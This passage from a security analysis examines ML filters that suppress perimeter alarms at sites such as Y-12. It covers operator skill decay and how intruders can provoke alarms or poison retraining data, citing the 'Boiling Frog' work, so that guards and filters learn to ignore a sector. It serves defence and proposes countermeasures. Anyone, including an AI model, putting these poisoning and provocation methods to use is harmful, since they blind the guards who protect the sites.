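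Taking over is hard for someone who no longer does the work. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than average, but he has had less practice than an operator who controls the plant by hand. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. She also warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

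At Y-12's estimated 860 alarms a day, a full-time operator would assess about 63,000 alarms a year. A filter that removed 99% of them would leave about 630. If the filter broke down on a rainy day with 5,000 alarms, about 208 would arrive each hour, and even an operator in full practice can assess only about 80 an hour. The site would therefore need extra people ready to assess alarms or patrol the fence, as well as operators in practice.

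A breakdown of this kind would at least be obvious, as Bainbridge thought all failures of automatic systems should be. If the filter began to suppress every alarm from one camera, the failure would be harder to notice, because the console would only become a little quieter.

### Which skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how quickly people lose skills they do not use. People lost almost nothing immediately after training. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed.

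Laboratory studies produced 88% of these results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers only research relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear straight-line relationship with time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills that involve movement, criticises earlier reviews for relying on few studies, most of them over short periods. The figure of 1.4 is therefore a rough guide at best. It also describes people who stopped completely, whereas an operator with a filter still assesses a few alarms.

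Airline pilots are in a similar position, because they fly constantly but leave most of the flying to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with various aids switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer turned off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position, deciding what came next and recognising a failed instrument.

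When pilots flew by hand along a route stored in the computer, they missed about one in ten assigned altitudes during the approach to the airport area, by less than 1,000 feet on average. When they also had to navigate by radio beacons, they missed 5 of 32, by an average of 4,686 feet. An error that large suggests that the pilots forgot or misunderstood a step rather than flew clumsily. None of them practised with beacons, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of skill.

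Alarm assessment consists almost entirely of the kind of skill that deteriorated badly. The table shows how an operator's practice would change at a site with 30 zones and 860 alarms a day if a filter suppressed 99% of them evenly.

| Skill | Practice without the filter | Practice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging unclear video | about 290 clips a shift | about three clips a shift |
| Knowing what is normal in each zone | about 2,100 alarms per zone a year | about 21 |
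| Noticing events that fit no category | any event that sets off a sensor | only those that the filter takes for a possible intruder |
| Seeing a track across several alarms | every alarm is visible | only if the filter passes the whole track |
| Using the radio, controlling doors, keeping records | daily | daily |
| Directing the response to an intruder | drills only | drills only |

Operators learn what is normal from harmless alarms, so this knowledge is easy to undervalue. An operator who has closed hundreds of them in one zone knows how the fence moves in a west wind, where the deer cross and when the cleaners leave, so he can notice a shadow that was not there last week. A recruit who started after the filter was installed would know only what someone had told him.

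Operators may have less skill to lose in recognising intruders. Bainbridge argued that people develop such working knowledge only through use and feedback. An operator without a filter gets plenty of practice but almost never learns whether he was right. With a filter, he might therefore lose much of his knowledge of the site but little of his ability to spot a person, which few sites have measured.

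### Scheduled work without the filter

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, but did not test the idea. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI move their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Like Bainbridge, they recommend regular work without the automation, as one of several measures for hospitals.

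The Polish doctors already had that remedy, since they did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived. That is far more than any site would schedule, but their detection rate still fell. The doctors studied by Okumura and colleagues worked in a centre where half the rooms had no AI, and their detection rate did not fall. Unaided work may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, particularly if people carry over the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something.

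The case for regular work without AI is stronger in an alarm station than in colonoscopy, because a filter that suppresses alarms removes the operator's practice with them altogether. At 860 alarms a day, one unfiltered hour per shift would give the operator about 36 alarms, or 27 minutes of work. Over a year, the operator would see about 260 alarms from each zone instead of 21. On a day with 5,000 alarms, the operator could keep up with only about a third of the zones during that hour. The operator in the secondary station could keep the filtered display on during the hour so that alarms the filter ranked as urgent did not wait in a queue.

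### Drills and first judgements

Drills can cover situations that would not come up in an ordinary hour. Arthur and colleagues stressed overlearning, or continuing to train after a person can do the task, and expected skills to fade less when practice resembles real conditions. Casner and colleagues cited a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept well-learned control skills but lost much of their memory for procedures. Mental skills therefore need more frequent practice. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months.

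A site could store every sensor signal and video clip from a stormy night and replay them on a training console with the filter off. This would resemble a real breakdown more closely than a classroom exercise would, and the trainer could add recorded crossings by staff, as with seeded events. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for these cases, such as reasoning from what is known, because written procedures cannot cover every event.

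Another approach is to make the operator decide before the software shows its label, as radiologists did in the British breast screening study. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. Budzyń's team said in their reply to the letters that behavioural research suggests these methods might help restore critical thinking. Nobody appears to have tested whether they prevent deskilling. Hiding every label would save the operator no work, but a site could hide the label on one clip in ten to keep him in some practice.

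Whichever remedy a site chooses, it would need to check whether the remedy worked. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. An alarm station would have to start recording before the filter arrives, because it could not measure the operators' earlier skill afterwards. It would need about 200 test clips before the change and 200 after it to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of staged intruders that operators recognise. With one clip per shift and three shifts a day, each set would take a little over two months.

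## Alarms triggered on purpose

Someone planning a break-in can set off a sensor repeatedly beforehand, which may teach the guards to ignore its alarms. Squirrels may have produced this cry-wolf effect by accident at Y-12. If developers retrain a filter on the guards' verdicts, it can also learn to dismiss those alarms.

The documented thefts took place at museums and businesses, not nuclear sites, and none involved a machine learning filter. The inspectors who studied the Y-12 break-in did not report that the activists had set off alarms beforehand to wear the guards down.

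### The Athens gallery theft

Early on 9 January 2012, a thief took a Picasso, a Mondrian and an old drawing from the National Gallery in Athens. Greek police arrested a construction worker in 2021, and *The biggest mistake of my life* (Stoilas, 2021) quotes his confession. In it, he says he had watched the guards for about six months and knew that only one would be on duty. When he opened a balcony door, an alarm beeped, and the guard came by and found nobody. The thief then opened and closed the door several more times so that the guard would blame a technical fault. He went in hours later. He heard no siren in the galleries and assumed that the guard had switched off the sensors, but he had set off motion sensors, and the guard interrupted him.

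In *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum*, Boettcher (2012) reported for ABC News that, according to officials at the time, guards had disabled at least one alarm. The German broadcaster DW instead reports that the door alarm drew the guard away. Both may have happened. The thief could only guess what the guard was thinking. He told the court that he had not expected the theft to be so easy, according to ANA-MPA's *Man receives 6-year suspended prison sentence for stealing three paintings*.

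A Greek government report explains part of the guard's reaction. According to Security Magazine's *Serious Security Flaws Blamed for Picasso Heist* (2012), the report found that the alarm system already tended to ring for no reason, which the inspectors blamed on dead or missing batteries. It also found that the guards had never been trained for the job and that a strike had reduced their number. A fault was therefore a natural explanation for the beeps. The same beeps would have stood out in a building whose alarms seldom rang without cause, so repairing bad sensors also makes it harder to hide a deliberate alarm among accidental ones.

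The repetition should have made the guard more suspicious. Suppose that one alarm in 100 at such a door comes from a fault, one in a million from a person who keeps setting it off on purpose, and the rest from causes that do not recur, such as a gust of wind. Once the alarm has sounded many times in a night, the causes that do not recur are no longer plausible. If a fault and a person would produce the same pattern, a fault is now almost certain, but the chance of a person has risen a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Either way, somebody has to go to the door, to repair the alarm or to stop the intruder. A guard who tried the handle would have found the door unlocked.

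### Checks that found nothing

In other thefts it is harder to tell whether anyone provoked the alarms. Over Easter 2024, burglars took as much as $30 million from a cash warehouse in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *Police responded to alarm around time of $30 million L.A. heist* (2024) reports that police had answered 13 alarm calls there in the previous year, one of them the night before the theft, and had judged all of them false. The head of a security company suggested that criminals had been testing the building, but this was a guess. A building can easily produce 13 false alarms a year, about one a month, without anyone provoking them. On the day of the theft police answered three more alarms and classed one as valid, but did not find the thieves.

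At a bank in Redding, California, the vault alarm sounded several times in five weeks while thieves were apparently chiselling through the concrete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank's Vault Alarm Was Right After All*, police found the bank "secure" each time, but they had checked the doors and windows and not the roof. HuffPost's *Hatton Garden Guard Arrived At Site During Heist* describes trial evidence of a similar mistake in the 2015 burglary of safe deposit boxes in Hatton Garden, London. A guard found the front doors and fire escape secure while the burglars were still at work. The building owner's son remembered that an insect or something like it had caused an earlier alarm, and he thought this one was probably false too.

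Guards can be wrong about an alarm even when they go and look. A locked front door shows only that nobody came in that way, so the person checking has to inspect everything the sensor protects.

Guards may also discount alarms because someone tells them to. Before thieves broke into the Museum of Anthropology in Vancouver in 2008, a caller claiming to be from the alarm company told campus security to ignore any alarms, and they did, according to a CBC report quoted in *Clever Museum Theft* by the security writer Bruce Schneier. His *Burglars Foil Alarm Systems* (2006) describes a general pattern in which attackers make one part of a system fail so that the people around it draw the wrong conclusion. Some attackers only want to test the response. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a burglary crew that broke into a credit union and then withdrew to see whether the police would come.

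### How a filter can learn to ignore a sensor

An operator who distrusts a sensor may change his mind after a repair, and the operator on the next shift may never have distrusted it. A learned filter can preserve that distrust and apply it on every shift. Developers commonly retrain such a filter by adding recent alarms to its training data, with the operators' verdicts as the correct answers. If operators have dismissed a run of alarms from one sector, the retrained filter will tend to score similar alarms there as harmless and pass fewer of them. Operators then have fewer chances to record a different verdict, and the next update starts from a record in which the sector looks even safer.

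Honest mistakes can cause this loop, as the discussion of Deliberate Motion Analytics noted, but an adversary can also feed it deliberately without any operator error. If a person sets off a sensor and withdraws, an operator who checks the clip can correctly report seeing nobody. The error enters when the training record treats that report as meaning the alarm was harmless. The NRC would class such an alarm as false, meaning unexplained, rather than as a nuisance. Developers could preserve that distinction and keep unexplained alarms out of the training examples until someone finds a cause.

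Computer scientists call the deliberate corruption of training examples data poisoning. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) is an early demonstration on software that monitors network traffic for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with data. The software used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in past traffic. It treated those patterns as normal and raised an alarm when new traffic departed too far from them.

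The simulated attacker controlled one hub of a 12-hub research network and added junk traffic there in the week before the attack. This made the traffic on that route more variable, so a detector trained on that week's data was more likely to classify the attack as normal. The detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data and 24% when the junk had raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. In another version, which Rubinstein and colleagues called "Boiling Frog", the junk grew slowly over three weeks, and the attack had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. The attacker also did better when he used information about the hub's existing traffic than when he added junk at random.

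The group developed the idea further in *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009). The textbook chapter *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes poisoning that makes a detector miss attacks from poisoning that disrupts ordinary users. Provoked alarms at a perimeter could do both, by overloading the operator immediately and causing the filter to miss intrusions later.

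Some newer detectors are harder to mislead. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison neural networks that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks and keep learning from new data. On one dataset, the detector withstood the poisoning. Physical laws link a plant's measurements, which may leave an attacker fewer options than on a computer network.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues stress in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the application limits what an adversary can do. An alarm station limits him in some ways more than a network does. Junk data is easy to send over a network, whereas a person near a fence risks appearing on camera every time. But a good filter leaves few alarms for operators to judge, so each verdict has more weight in the filter's next update. If the filter passes 1% of 860 alarms a day, operators judge only about 260 a month. These comparisons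 extrapolate from other fields, since the experiments used computer networks and industrial plants, not perimeter sensors.

### What a suppressing filter hides

If the Athens gallery had used a filter that suppressed the door alarm as a likely fault, the guard would have had a quieter night and no reason to stop trusting the other alarms. But he would also have lost his best warning, which was that something at the balcony kept setting off the same alarm.

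| Arrangement | Provoked alarms that the operator sees | What comes to discount the sector |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | All | The operator |
| Fixed filter that labels alarms | All, perhaps marked harmless | The operator, with the label's encouragement |
| Fixed filter that suppresses alarms | Few or none | Neither, but nobody notices the provocation |
| Suppressing filter retrained on verdicts | Fewer after each update | The operator, and then the filter |

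Retraining on verdicts combines the weaknesses of the other arrangements. The operator sees the alarms long enough to dismiss them, then stops seeing them and has no chance to reconsider.

Unlike an ordinary filter miss, which gives the operator nothing to act on, alarms triggered on purpose leave a record before the real attempt, and guards can use it if someone checks in time.

### Making the provocation visible

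A site can have its software report a burst of suppressed alarms as a separate event. Operators might not watch the running count for each zone suggested earlier, but an event would appear on the console like any other alarm, need a recorded cause, and go to both alarm stations. One entry could stand for hundreds of suppressed signals, so operators would keep most of the time the filter saved them.

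The software would have to compare zones, because a storm disturbs many of them at once, while a person or a broken sensor usually disturbs one. Some deliberate alarms would also come too slowly to look like a burst. A supervisor who compared each sector with its own history every few weeks would have a better chance of noticing these.

Burst reports can also produce false alarms, and an adversary could provoke those too. But there should be few enough burst reports for someone to investigate every one in person.

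### Reviewing each update

Developers can freeze the filter between updates so that operators' dismissals don't immediately change which alarms it passes. A second person can then review the operators' verdicts before they become training examples. At 45 seconds each, reviewing the month's 260 alarms in the example would take a little over three hours. The reviewer should judge each clip without seeing the first verdict, and should investigate any sector that accounts for an unusual share of the dismissals.

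If a filter is frozen after being fitted to summer conditions, it may pass many more nuisance alarms when the leaves fall, and operators will want a quick fix. A site could plan reviewed updates before each season so that nobody has to rush one.

Automatically discarding training examples that look odd may not remove the poisoned ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, devised three attacks that got past a wide range of such cleaning methods. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many harmless-looking examples an attacker would need before a given detector accepted a real attack. A site could ask its vendor for a similar estimate before agreeing to any retraining.

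The site can test a new version of the filter, whatever data it was trained on. Suppose the site keeps 300 recordings of staged intrusions, ten from each of 30 zones, that developers never use for training. The current filter passes 285 of them, or 95%, to operators. If each monthly update missed three more, every version would be only one percentage point worse than the last, but after a year the filter would pass 249, or 83%. The reviewer therefore has to compare each version with the first approved one as well as with the previous one.

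The total can also hide a failure in one zone. If the filter went from passing ten recordings in a zone to passing five, the total would fall only from 285 to 280, so the site needs a result for every zone. Ten recordings per zone are still a coarse test, because a filter that misses about a quarter of such intruders in a zone would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). When the site replaces a camera, it also has to record new crossings there, because the old recordings no longer resemble what the filter will receive.

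### Before anyone discounts a sector

US rules prevent an operator from changing the status of a detection point without a second operator's agreement. This would have given some protection in Athens, where a single guard was on duty. But the rule covers only formal changes, and an operator can discount a sector by closing its alarms quickly. A filter update that suppresses most of a sector's alarms has much the same effect as switching the sensors off, so a site could require the same agreement for it.

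Even if two people at consoles agree to discount a sector, someone should first inspect the sensor and the ground it covers, and either find a cause or record that there is none. Until then, the site should treat the alarms as unexplained, not harmless, and keep its full response to the sector. If someone telephones to ask the site to ignore an alarm, staff should call the company back on a number the site already holds. The site also needs a deadline for any repair, because temporary arrangements at Y-12 lasted for months.

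City police forces face the same problem with burglar alarms and have often moved the other way. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that between 20 and 25 US cities had adopted verified response, in which police generally wait for someone else to confirm a break-in before they come. That is a sensible way to save effort on shop alarms, but it would be dangerous at a nuclear site, where a single intruder could do so much harm. The center also describes a recommendation by police chiefs that alarm companies tell the owner about every activation. This would transfer better to a nuclear site, which could send each unexplained alarm to a named manager who can order an inspection and a repair.

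Sites could rehearse these situations by triggering alarms on purpose. A trainer could send an operator several alarms from one sector, none with a visible cause, and see whether the operator asks for a patrol or starts closing the alarms faster.
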